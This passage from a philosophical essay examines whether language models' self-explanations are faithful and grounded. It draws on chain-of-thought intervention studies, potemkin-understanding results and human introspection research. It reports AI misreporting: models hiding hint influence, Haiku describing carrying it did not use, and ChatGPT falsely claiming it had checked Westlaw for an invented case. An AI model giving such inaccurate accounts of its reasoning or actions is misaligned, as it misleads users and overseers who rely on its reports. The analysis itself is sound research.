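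This training may teach models about only one kind of test rather than about themselves. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method by Hase and Potts that raised scores by 35 percentage points on questions with hints but by only two on more general questions. Karvonen and colleagues therefore trained models on varied cases from their own investigations, asking them whether a particular edit to a prompt would change a particular behaviour. The models improved on new cases of this sort and on questions with hints, which the training had not targeted. Training them to give open-ended explanations had weaker, mixed results.

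The researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B on the data about Qwen3-8B's behaviour, and it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did after the same training. Qwen's correct predictions may therefore rest on general facts about how it behaves, which another model can learn equally well. Such predictions need not be correct only by luck, since they come from a large record of experiments. But they could become false if Qwen's behaviour changed and its stored information about that behaviour did not, which is the situation Guo and colleagues created.

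### Which correct explanations are lucky

The results differ partly because the studies test different kinds of knowledge. A model can correctly report that high blood pressure counts towards its diagnosis of heart disease without being able to identify the reading at which the diagnosis changes. Its explanations would then help an observer predict many of its diagnoses, but it would fail if a clinician asked for the smallest change that would alter one.

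How accurate an explanation appears also depends on how it is scored. Suppose a model correctly names four symptoms that influenced its diagnosis but omits a decisive hint. The explanation fails a hint test, but it may still score well on predictive value, because the symptoms help an observer predict the model's diagnoses of other patients. It could also score well on a measure that compares explanations with human reasons, even if none of those symptoms had influenced the model.

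The table gives a verdict on the correct explanations in each study. These verdicts are inferences from the results, since none of the studies was designed to measure luck.

| Evidence | Did the researchers train the model to explain itself? | How far luck explains the correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, on hints | No | Considerably, where a hint could easily have been present |
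| Mayne, on the smallest change | No | Considerably, because most attempts fail |
| Randl and colleagues, on words that mattered | No | Considerably, where the model could easily have decided unlike a person |
| *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, on similar cases | No | Little where models share their reasons, but possibly a good deal elsewhere |
| Plunkett and colleagues, on weights | Yes, after a first test without it | Much less, because common sense could not supply the random weights |
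| Guo and colleagues, on removing a cue | Yes | Little within the trained task, because explanations mostly follow changes in behaviour |

Even in the best results, at 88% accuracy, Guo and colleagues' model was wrong in about one case in eight. Many of its correct explanations might therefore count as lucky by Heller's strict standard, but most would not by Pritchard's more lenient 2005 standard.

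All these tests concern how an answer depends on the input. Karvonen and colleagues explicitly treat an explanation as a claim about behaviour, not about the computation inside the model. On Grimm's account, seeing that one would have answered differently without a hint is already some understanding of one's own reasoning. But one can see this and still be wrong about every step between the hint and the answer.

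Haiku's explanation of its sum shows how large that gap can be. The model described carrying, which was not the method it used. Tests that only change the numbers will not expose the mistake, because both methods give the same answers. Researchers would have to change the model's method without changing its answers, then see whether it described the new method.

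## Whether the answer rests on the explanation

A teacher asks on an exam whether the sum of two odd numbers is always even. One student has a good proof in her notebook: every odd number is one more than an even number, and the two extra ones make two. She writes "yes" because it sounds right to her, without thinking of the proof. When the teacher asks for a reason, she copies out the proof. Her answer is correct and the proof is an excellent reason for it, but it isn't why she gave that answer. She would have written "yes" even if the proof had contained a mistake.

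Philosophers would say her answer lacks the right basing relation to the proof. The basing relation holds when someone believes or does something because of a given reason. Most philosophers think knowledge requires this relation, since someone who has good evidence but goes by a hunch is as likely to be wrong as someone with only the hunch.

On causal theories of basing, a belief rests on a reason if the reason produces or sustains the belief. The student could start with a hunch, check it against the proof, and from then on believe it because of the proof. A causal theory also has to exclude the wrong kinds of cause. Suppose seeing the proof makes the student nervous, and she always writes "yes" when nervous. The proof would then cause her answer without being her reason for it.

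On doxastic theories ("doxastic" means "to do with belief"), the student's answer rests on the proof if she believes that the proof is a good reason for it. In 1971 Keith Lehrer argued against causal theories with the example of a lawyer whose faith in tarot cards convinces him that his client is innocent. The lawyer then works out that the evidence proves it, but the crime is so horrible that only the cards keep him convinced. Lehrer thinks the lawyer knows that his client is innocent, because he sees that the evidence proves it. Many philosophers disagree, and some, such as Keith Korcz, combine causal and doxastic theories.

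The causal version is easier to test in a machine, because researchers can change a stated reason and see whether the answer changes. The doxastic version would require the model to treat something as a reason for its answer, which is close to the second-order computation that Singh and colleagues look for.

The student may understand why the sum is even although she answered from a hunch, since she can follow the proof and explain it to a friend. But her answer is no evidence that she understands, because she would have given it without the proof. If the proof never guided any of her answers, we would doubt that she understood it. When someone asks her about three odd numbers, she should be able to see that the three extra ones make the sum odd. If she can only guess, she is like the boy who repeats the fire chief's words. Understanding a subject therefore seems to require an explanation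 that *can* guide a person's answers, though it need not guide every one.

Basing matters more directly when people explain their own reasoning. "I said yes because of the proof" is a claim about basing, and it would be false if the student said it. The order of events does not settle whether such a claim is true. Haiku explained its sum only after answering, but a woman who says she took an umbrella because of the forecast is also explaining afterwards, and her explanation is true if the forecast made her take the umbrella.

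### Advice that works for the wrong reason

Chacón Sartori argues that the outputs of language models systematically lack proper basing relations. His evidence comes from two experiments, which he ran mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 around the start of 2026. In each round, the model read some measurements, stated a hypothesis about what was wrong, chose a change from a fixed list and learned its effect.

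In one experiment, the model tuned ten small programs by giving instructions to a compiler, the software that translates a program into commands for the processor. The measurements showed little of what was happening inside the processor. In the other experiment, the model adjusted the hyperparameters (the settings that control training) of a small neural network that classifies images. There it had direct evidence of whether errors were shrinking and whether training had become unstable.

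Chacón Sartori counted an action as successful if it improved the result, and an explanation as successful if the measurements changed as the hypothesis implied.

| | Compiler tuning | Hyperparameter tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Successful actions | 72% | 60% |
| Successful explanations | 41% | 90% |
| Difference | +31 points | −30 points |

His example of an action that succeeds while its explanation fails is the program jacobi-2d, which vectorisation was supposed to speed up by reducing memory failures. The program ran up to 1.27% faster, but the failure rate stayed at about 22.17% to 22.18%. In the other experiment, the model correctly recognised that a new training method had made training unstable. It capped the gradients, the signals that determine how the network changes, in response, but the network's error score on images outside its training set rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

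Chacón Sartori suggests that the model combines the measurements with rules of thumb from its training text, relying mostly on the rules when the measurements are poor. These rules come from decades of advice about compilers, which often works even when the usual rationale is wrong for the program at hand. Good measurements make diagnosis easy, but the model still has to choose a remedy, and its rules of thumb for that are less reliable.

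He concludes that understanding requires three things. The system's reasoning must be consistent (coherence), its explanations must track observable causes (grounding), and it must act as it does because of its correct explanations (basing). The model had only coherence when it tuned compilers. When it tuned hyperparameters, it also had grounding but not basing. He calls such a model the "anti-craftsman" because a craftsman may have a skill he can't explain, while the model always has explanations but its actions do not come from them.

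Chacón Sartori acknowledges several limits. Two domains can show that explanation and action diverge in opposite directions, but not how often. He did not vary the quality of the measurements while keeping everything else fixed, so the cause may instead be the longer list of possible changes in the second experiment or the weaker rules of thumb. A measurement can also happen to change as predicted, or miss a real effect. He estimates that this makes the individual rates uncertain by 10 to 15 points. He regards the three conditions as necessary for understanding but leaves open whether they are sufficient.

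Another of his experiments gives further reason for caution about the headline figures. He varied how many earlier rounds of compiler tuning the model could see. Average action success was 33.3% with five rounds and 20% with ten, both far below 72%. He takes the decline as a sign that the model does not base its choices on accumulated evidence. But success on one program fell from 50% to zero while success on another rose from zero to 40%, so the decline in the average may be mostly noise.

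### Why success rates cannot settle the matter

For centuries people avoided swamps because they wrongly thought that bad air caused malaria. This helped, because the mosquitoes that carry malaria breed in swamps. Claude's recommendation of vectorisation may likewise have rested entirely on its false hypothesis about memory.

A failed action can also rest on a correct explanation. A doctor may correctly diagnose an infection and prescribe an antibiotic because of the diagnosis, and the antibiotic may still fail. Capping the gradients is a standard response to unstable training, so we would expect it from a model acting on its diagnosis.

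The rates also do not show how often action and explanation succeeded together. If both rates cover the same rounds, the two could have succeeded together in anywhere from 13% to 41% of compiler-tuning rounds and 50% to 60% of hyperparameter-tuning rounds. Even an exact figure would not establish basing, because a correct explanation can accompany a successful action without producing it. A better test would be to replace the model's hypothesis before it chose an action and see whether the choice changed. The experiment could have included this test because the model stated its hypothesis before acting.

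These explanations are also about processors and neural networks, not the model's own reasoning. If Claude recommended vectorisation because of its hypothesis about memory, "I recommended it to reduce memory failures" is a faithful self-explanation, even though the hypothesis is false.

Chacón Sartori describes jacobi-2d as a case of epistemic luck, but the explanation was false, so only the action can have been lucky. Even the action may not have been very lucky, since he thinks such actions succeed because the model's rules of thumb contain good advice, and that advice would presumably have worked on many similar programs. Explanations that are true by luck are more likely to be among the 41% that matched the measurements, because some of those measurements may have changed for unrelated reasons.

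His claim that the data show the three conditions are necessary is also too strong. Experiments can show that a model lacks coherence, grounding or basing, but not that understanding requires them. Someone who accepts Lipton's account of tacit understanding would deny that understanding requires a stated explanation.

### Definitions that do not guide their use

A more direct way to find out whether an explanation guides a model is to ask the model to apply it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) had seven models define and then use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. They were wrong a little over a quarter of the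 time when judging whether something was an example of the concept (a failure score of 0.55, where guessing scores 1).

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word did not rhyme.

A definition is usually a good test of whether a person understands a concept. Mancoridis and colleagues explain this by considering all the ways in which people might interpret a concept. An interpretation *f* assigns 1 to everything it counts as correct, such as a definition or an example, and 0 to everything else. Let *f*\* be the right interpretation and *F*ₕ the set of interpretations that people could have. A set of questions *S* is a "keystone" if it is a smallest set for which

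if *f* ∈ *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

No person can answer all these questions correctly and still misunderstand the concept, because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will get both the definition and the poems wrong. But a model's interpretation may lie outside *F*ₕ, the set of human interpretations, so the model can pass the test and still misapply the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages of that name.

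A definition may have played a part in an answer even if the answer doesn't satisfy it. A person can know what iambic pentameter is, try to follow the rule, and still write a line that breaks it. GPT-4o's failed rhyme is better evidence that the definition played no part, because the model could state the rule and recognise that it had broken it, yet neither ability prevented the mistake. But Mancoridis and colleagues judged from examples that people who understood the concepts would not fail in these ways. Scores from human participants would have been stronger evidence.

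These models are also old by now, and newer ones may do better. In a separate test, models produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then judged it in a new query. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is no better than guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and the reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03. Another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, was almost as consistent as o3-mini, scoring 0.04, but still failed 52% of the editing tasks.

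### Cutting and editing a chain of thought

A reasoning model can write out a definition or a hypothesis before it answers, so its answer could depend on what it has written. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) separates the question of whether the answer depends on the chain of thought from the question of whether the chain discloses everything in the prompt that influenced the answer. Tests with hints measure the second. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) lists causal relevance and causal dependence as requirements for a faithful chain, along with completeness and soundness. A chain can meet some of these requirements without the others, since an answer might depend on every written step and also on a hint that the chain never mentions.

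In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested whether models need their chains of thought by cutting them short or removing steps. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes this from testing whether a chain *constrains* what follows, in which researchers insert an error and see whether it affects the outcome. The two tests can give different results because a model that could answer correctly without its chain may still follow an error in it, as a driver who knows the way home may still follow a wrong map.

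Many reasoning steps seem to come too late to produce the answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied nine open models on seven sets of reasoning problems. At each step they used the model's activations to estimate how probable the correct answer already was, and counted the model as committed to that answer when the estimate was above 30%. They also checked whether the written reasoning had stated the answer yet. The two measures agreed at only 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches they classified, the estimate had already settled while the model went on writing. Replacing these later steps with other text left accuracy almost unchanged.

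A probability of 30% is a low standard for commitment, although Li and colleagues report similar results with thresholds from 10% to 50%. The replacement test is stronger evidence, but some of the later steps may have been checks, which don't change an answer that is already right. Similarly, a mathematician may see the answer first and write the proof afterwards. If a flaw in the proof would have changed her mind, her belief depends on the proof even though the proof did not produce it.

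Models can also reach the right answer after researchers damage their reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered the chains of thought of nine open models in seven ways, such as adding a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The models generally recovered when they resumed their reasoning. Recovery often involved expressions of doubt such as "wait", and some damaged chains grew by more than 200%. This recovery does not show that the steps had no effect on the answer, because a model may rely on its reasoning while correcting it, as a person does when she repairs a mistake in a proof.

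Rewording a chain of reasoning while keeping its meaning, however, made the models less accurate, so the answer depended partly on the style of the text and not just on the reasons in it. This is closer to the case of the student whose proof makes her nervous, and it shows why an answer can depend on a chain without being based on the reasons in it.

Redundant steps make it harder to tell whether an answer rests on the explanation. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that altering or deleting a single step rarely made a meaningful difference, because models could recover the answer from the other steps. A belief based on two proofs can likewise survive the loss of either one. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reduces this problem by corrupting one step and removing all later ones, but the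 earlier steps may still contain what the model needs.

Some chains of thought clearly affect what a model does. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) concludes that when a navigation model writes its reasoning first, the reasoning drives its decision. To rule out that the model was merely copying words such as "left", researchers ran a test in which they kept the reasoning plausible but reversed its conclusion about which way to turn. But a model that copied only the final direction would presumably respond the same way, and its decision would then rest on the stated conclusion rather than the reasons for it.

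Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) use a stricter test in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* They gave small models lists of invented facts of the form "the *r* of X is Y". The models had to follow two to six links from one name to the next, stating each name on the way to the answer. For each step, the researchers also ran a version of the problem in which that step led to a different name. They copied the activations for that name into the original run, at the place where the model had stated the step. They counted the step as supporting the answer only if the answer changed to the one the new name implied.

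In Qwen3-4B, 76.9% of steps met this standard. When the researchers put the same activations at a random place, the answer changed in this way only 11.3% of the time. Requiring a particular new answer helps rule out the wrong kinds of cause, since a disturbance alone would seldom produce exactly that name.

The usual method, which edits the written name and lets the model continue, gave a higher figure, 88.2%. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how far answers depend on the stated steps, especially on easy problems, where the gap was about 20 points. But part of the gap may come from their own method. Even when they altered the activations for the original fact in the prompt, the expected answer appeared only 83% of the time. Copying activations also leaves the old name in the text, which gives the model conflicting information.

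A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, relied less on what it wrote. The proportion of steps that supported its answer fell from 68.4% with two links to 29.7% with six, while Qwen3-4B's stayed between 75% and 79%. The problems were artificial and the tests covered only two models from one family, but the results count against the general claim that language models' answers are not based on their explanations. On a causal theory of basing, most of Qwen3-4B's answers rested on its stated steps.

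A doxastic theory would also require the model to represent its answer as resting on a step in its reasoning. To treat a step as a reason, a model presumably has to be able to judge whether the step is sound. Von Recum and colleagues report that o3 found the first mistake in 91% of faulty chains of arithmetic, compared with 44% for the older GPT-4. But a model could judge a step correctly without representing its answer as resting on it.

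### Understanding in the mechanism

So far we have looked for a connection between a model's answers and its explanations. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) locate understanding in the internal mechanisms that produce the answers. They think understanding consists in grasping connections, and they distinguish three tiers of it.

*Conceptual understanding* means that a model connects different appearances of the same thing. Claude 3 Sonnet had a feature that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When researchers fixed this feature at ten times its usual maximum, Claude wrote that it was the bridge, so the feature must influence what the model writes.

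*State-of-the-world understanding* connects such features into facts, and in some cases keeps track of a changing situation. Researchers trained the model Othello-GPT only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. A single move can flip many discs, so the lists do not directly show which squares are black or white. But the researchers could read the board's state from the model's activations. When they altered a disc in this internal representation, the model produced moves that were legal only on the altered board.

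Beckmann and Queloz retell a story about a crow that listens to two people calling out their moves in a game of Othello and then begins to call legal moves itself. Seeds near its perch are laid out like the board. If someone rearranges the seeds, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new position. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the crow must be keeping track of the board and "basing its calls on that".

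At the highest tier, *principled understanding*, a compact mechanism replaces a collection of memorised facts. Researchers trained a small network to add numbers on a loop of 113, where 55 + 71 = 13 because the count returns to zero after 112. The network first memorised its examples, and after about 10,000 passes through them it began to get new sums right. It had learned to treat each number as an angle on a circle and to add the angles. In simplified form, it gives each possible answer *c* to the sum of *a* and *b* the score

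score(*c*) = Σₖ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113),

where *k* takes five different values. For the correct answer, every cosine equals 1. A single low value of *k* would give 12 and 14 almost the same score as 13, but adding the five cosines makes the correct answer stand out.

Beckmann and Queloz think that this mechanism functionally satisfies the main conditions for explanatory understanding, including the abilities that Grimm and Hills associate with grasping. That seems too generous, because the network cannot give or follow an explanation, which Hills requires. It also cannot compute the sum on a loop of 12, because its angles are fractions of 113, so it misses how the answer depends on the size of the loop. Beckmann and Queloz partly allow for this by distinguishing "crystallized" understanding, which a model acquires in training, from "fluid" understanding, which would let it discover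 a new principle while solving a problem.

Their cases still show a gap in Chacón Sartori's argument. Othello-GPT's moves rest on its internal representation of the board, although it never explains them. A chat model could have equally good internal grounds for an action but add an unrelated explanation, and so combine the craftsman's skill with the anti-craftsman's commentary.

This suggests that a system can understand a subject while misdescribing its own reasoning. A teacher might add 36 and 59 by turning them into 35 and 60, then show her class how to carry the one and sincerely say she got her answer that way. She would be wrong about her own reasoning, but nobody would conclude that she does not understand addition. Haiku's false report does not show that it fails to understand addition either. Beckmann and Queloz even see some resemblance to carrying in the mechanisms that find the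 last digits of its sum.

However, the teacher can also see why both methods give 95. It is less clear that anything in a model connects how it adds with how it explains the addition. Beckmann and Queloz describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel with little central control. Some apply general principles, while others depend on memorised text or superficial patterns.

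Beckmann and Queloz give the example of a model that has a mechanism for judging whether an argument is logically valid. The model is still less likely to accept a valid argument about apples if the premises are absurd, because mechanisms that respond to the content outweigh the one that responds to the logic. The model contains the right principle, but its answer may not rest on that principle. Locating understanding in mechanisms therefore does not remove the need for a basing relation. To credit a model with understanding why its answer is right, we would need to know that the mechanism embodying the principle produced that answer, and Beckmann and Queloz accept that even broad success on tests cannot show this.

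An answer can also rest on both a mechanism and a written explanation. Suppose a model adds two twelve-digit numbers by writing out each carried digit. If changing one of those digits changes the rest of the sum accordingly, the answer rests on the written steps, and "I carried the one" is a faithful self-explanation. Haiku said the same thing after adding 36 and 59, but it had not used that method. The model may understand carrying in both cases, but only the long sum would be evidence of it.

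## The comparison with human self-explanation

A teacher who misreports how she added two numbers still understands addition. Cases like hers suggest a general reply to the argument against self-explanations, the parity argument:

1. People often lack access to what caused their judgements.
2. We rightly credit them with understanding anyway.

Therefore a lack of access cannot by itself show that a machine does not understand.

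A similar argument is common in debates about whether to trust automated decisions. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, calls it the "equal opacity argument" and finds versions of it in work by Cameron Buckner and by John Zerilli and colleagues. They point out that people often justify their decisions with reasons they made up afterwards, and conclude that we should not demand more of machines. Peters objects that they wrongly infer from people's *frequent* mistakes about their reasons that human decisions are *never* more transparent than a machine's.

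The parity argument can avoid that slide, because it needs only one clear case of understanding without access to one's own reasoning. But in that case, the person must lack access to the same reasoning that produced the understanding. A woman who is wrong about why she bought some stockings but understands a proof is not such a case, since she may know exactly how she arrived at the proof.

### What people say about their choices

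The best-known evidence that people lack access to their own reasoning comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one study, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

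In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later answered questions such as "Name a detergent." Memorising a related pair raised the frequency of the target answer (here, "Tide") from 10% to 20%. Students explained that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all of them could remember nearly all of the pairs.

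Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment that resembles the tests in which language models follow a hint without mentioning it. Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When someone was stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. The person typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum within 45 seconds. Slightly less than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier gave some people a useless hint first, by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them said the useless hint had helped and the swinging cord had not.

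Nisbett and Wilson propose that when people are asked why they did something, they judge what would plausibly cause such an action rather than consult a memory of the process. Their reports are correct when the real cause happens to be a plausible one, but even then the reports come from a theory and not from introspection. People who give correct reports this way are like Carrier, the hypothetical model that carries digits but says it does only because people usually say they do.

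Nisbett tested this explanation with Nancy Bellows. Women read a job applicant's file and made four judgements about her. The researchers varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The participants said how much each fact had influenced each judgement. Observers who had not read the file guessed how much such facts would influence their own judgements. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match.

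| Judgement of the applicant | Participants' reports and the real effects | Participants' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| How intelligent she was | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| How sympathetic she would be | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The participants were right about what had influenced their judgement of her intelligence, but so were the observers, whose guesses correlated with the real effects at 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. Researchers now apply much the same standard to language models when they test for privileged access. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, models' own explanations helped observers slightly more than other models' explanations did. By that standard, those models showed some self-knowledge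 and the women in this experiment showed none, although the measures are too different to show how large the gap is.

### Objections to the experiments

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. In some of the studies, the hidden influence may have been only one of several causes, and people who named another may have identified a more important one. This possibility does little to support the shoppers' explanations, because the stockings were identical and a difference in quality could not have caused their choice.

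Adair and Spinner (1981) argue in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* that the review of earlier research was selective and that participants may have been responding to what they thought the experimenters wanted. They also consider the comparison with observers a confounded test. Observers may guess correctly because they know from their own experience how such facts affect people. If so, their agreement with the participants doesn't show that the participants were guessing too. But this explains the result for intelligence better than the result for liking, where participants and observers made the same mistakes.

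Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that several of the studies used the wrong statistical tests. They reanalysed the data on the job applicant and found clear evidence that participants had access to their own mental processes. They argued that psychologists should ask when people have this access rather than whether they have it.

More recently, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) has argued that sceptics of introspection confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and introspection with reasoning about a decision afterwards. A shopper might be aware of comparing the pairs from left to right and settling on the last, yet have no idea why the last one seemed best. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it does not make her explanation correct. If she says she chose the pair because of its knit, she is making a false claim about what caused her choice.

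Other psychologists have been more optimistic about what people can report. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* contrasts Nisbett and Wilson with Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who argued in 1984 that verbal reports should again become a rich source of data. In five studies in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people chose between options with several attributes, such as homes to rent, and then reported how they had chosen. The researchers used computational models to infer how people had made their choices and compared the results with the reports. Morris describes the work as evidence that people can introspect on how they choose. Plunkett and colleagues used a similar design in their experiment with invented shoppers, where language models' reports were also informative.

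So people often miss influences that nobody would think of, such as the position of a pair of stockings, but may be much better at recognizing what influenced them when they weigh attributes listed in front of them. This is consistent with the parity argument, whose first premise is only that people *often* lack access.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the participant why she had chosen it. Most participants did not notice the switch and explained a choice they had not made. According to the BPS Research Digest, these explanations did not differ from explanations of real choices in emotional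 engagement, detail or confidence. The researchers call this choice blindness. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Hall, Johansson and colleagues present it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which psychologists cited constantly but no longer pursued with experiments.

The effect extends beyond faces to taste and smell. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010), shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas and chose one. The researchers then secretly switched the samples, so that shoppers explained their choice while sampling the one they had rejected. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the flavors were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

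Petter Johansson, who led the study of faces, told the BPS Research Digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the switch but were too embarrassed to mention it. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* (McLaughlin and Somerville, 2013) also reports that the effect persists after accounting for attention, engagement and social pressure.

Even so, choice blindness is indirect evidence about access to causes. The participants were explaining a choice they never made, so there was no true explanation. At most, they could have noticed that their real reasons did not fit. The experiments are stronger evidence that people often cannot tell by introspection whether a reason guided them or only came to mind when someone asked. The same problem applies to Carrier's story about looking back over its steps.

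Lindsey ran a similar test on a language model, Claude Opus 4.1, by planting the word "bread" in its reply. The model disowned the word unless he had also altered its activations. This looks better than most people's performance with the photographs, but "bread" was out of place in the reply, whereas participants might well have chosen the face they had rejected.

### Interpreting oneself

Some dramatic human cases involve patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. In most people, the left half controls speech and the right hand. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient a chicken's claw that only the left half of his brain could see and a snowy scene that only the right half could see. From a set of pictures, he chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. The half that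 controlled his speech had not seen the snow, and when they asked about the shovel, he said that you need one to clean out the chicken shed.

This resembles Haiku's situation, since Haiku learned to explain sums separately from learning to do them. But very few people have had this surgery, they had been ill for years before it, and it cut a connection that other people still have. Their cases show what the speaking half does when it lacks information, but not how often it lacks information in an intact brain.

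On Peter Carruthers's theory, people are always interpreting themselves, whether or not they have had surgery. The behaviour they interpret includes inner speech, as Peters notes, so each person has more cues about themselves than others do, but of the same kind. If Carruthers is right, a model that explains an answer by reading its own chain of thought is doing something quite similar, except that others can read the chain too.

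Matthew Boyle rejects the idea that self-knowledge depends on access of any kind. Roessler, in *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge*, illustrates Boyle's view with an expert on international affairs who believes that a third world war is coming. When asked how she knows that she believes this, she answers that she has just judged that war is coming, and that people's judgements are good evidence of their beliefs. Boyle says he would want to speak "to the believer herself", not to her biographer. In his view, a person who judges that war is coming is already aware of believing it and needs no evidence.

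If Boyle is right, requiring a machine to have grounds for knowing what it believes means requiring something that people don't have either. But knowing what one believes is different from knowing what caused the belief. The shoppers knew which stockings they preferred and gave reasons when asked. They were wrong only about what had led them to that preference.

### When reflection goes wrong

The philosopher Hilary Kornblith uses findings like these against the idea that reflection makes beliefs more respectable. He argues that reflecting on a belief mostly ratifies it. People feel that they are checking the belief, but they often invent reasons they never had and end up more confident without being more accurate. If he is right, anyone who says understanding requires reflectively accessible grounds is asking machines for something that does people little good. His claim may be too sweeping,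 since people who overrate their understanding of zips tend to discover this when they try to explain how one works.

Nagel (2024), in *Reflection, confabulation, and reasoning*, points out a tension between Kornblith's claim that reflection regularly misleads us about itself and his view that it is an ordinary psychological process, no different in kind from the rest of our thinking. She compares people with chatbots to find out when reflection goes wrong.

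Nagel's example of failure is the American lawyer Steven Schwartz, who in 2023 filed court papers that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. When he became suspicious, he asked ChatGPT whether one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was real. It replied that it had double-checked and that the case was in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. The version he was using had no access to either. Nagel explains that a chatbot's claim becomes part of the text it continues, so a supporting story can be a more probable continuation than a retraction.

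Yet reasoning step by step helped models of that period a great deal. In 2022, Google's PaLM solved 17.9% of a set of primary-school word problems after seeing one example with only its answer, and 58.1% after seeing the same example worked out step by step. PaLM could already do each small calculation, and writing out the steps let it use one result to reach the next. Nagel observes that GPT-4 already worked through such problems in steps without being asked to.

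People can also have the knowledge to solve a problem and fail to use it. In one experiment, participants who read a description of Linda, a stereotypical feminist, judged her more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller at all. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Teaching people the relevant rules for twenty minutes did not improve their answers to such problems, but training them to resist the easy answer did.

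Nagel then gave GPT-4 her own problem about how many pizzas to order for a basketball tournament. It worked through the problem in stages and reached the correct answer, 39. When she asked how it had got there, it recounted those stages accurately and in slightly more detail. She also gave it the problem and asked for an answer in one short sentence, and it answered 61. When she asked about that answer, it calculated 41, stated that there had been a mistake, and finished with 64, which was also wrong, without explaining where 61 came from.

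On her account, a person explaining why she believes something looks for steps that lead to the belief. If she reached it by reasoning, she can remember the steps, so her explanation is likely to be true. If the belief was a random mistake, no good steps lead to it, and she ends up inventing some. Reflection is therefore least reliable when people need it most, as Kornblith also thinks. GPT-4's explanation of 39 was more than a confabulation if its answer depended on the written steps, and its failure without them suggests that it did. But this is only one problem, and studies that alter a chain of thought and check whether the answer changes provide much better evidence.

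Nagel adds an intermediate case, in which someone who used to solve a type of problem in stages now sees the answer at once. She can still legitimately give the stages as her reasons. Peters similarly argues that a doctor's intuitions may come from rules she once applied deliberately. In this sense, an adult who says "95" without thinking and then describes carrying could be explaining herself properly, if her quick skill grew out of carrying. Haiku's explanation would not qualify, because its two routes did not develop from the method it described. A model that had first written out each carried digit and then learned to do the same steps internally would have a better claim to be explaining its own reasoning.

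Unlike Kornblith, Nagel thinks that reflection benefits other people. When someone spells out her reasons, others can find any mistakes in them. Small groups do much better than individuals on a well-known logic puzzle, even when their members begin by arguing for two different wrong answers. Nagel concludes that our illusion of direct insight into our own reasoning does little harm, because the origin of a reason rarely matters for our purposes.

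But the origin matters a great deal for some claims. Nagel notes that a legal citation is proper only if it has the right causal history, which is not visible in the text. ChatGPT's invented cases looked just like real ones. Similarly, "I carried the one" is true only if the carrying led to the answer, but the sentence reads the same either way. A proof that 36 and 59 make 95, however, is equally good no matter who thought of it or when.

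### What we credit people with understanding

The parity argument also requires that people understand their own mental processes even when they lack access to them. But the shopper does not understand why she chose the stockings on the right, even if she understands stockings very well. Similarly, the students knew plenty about Tide but did not understand why it had come to mind.

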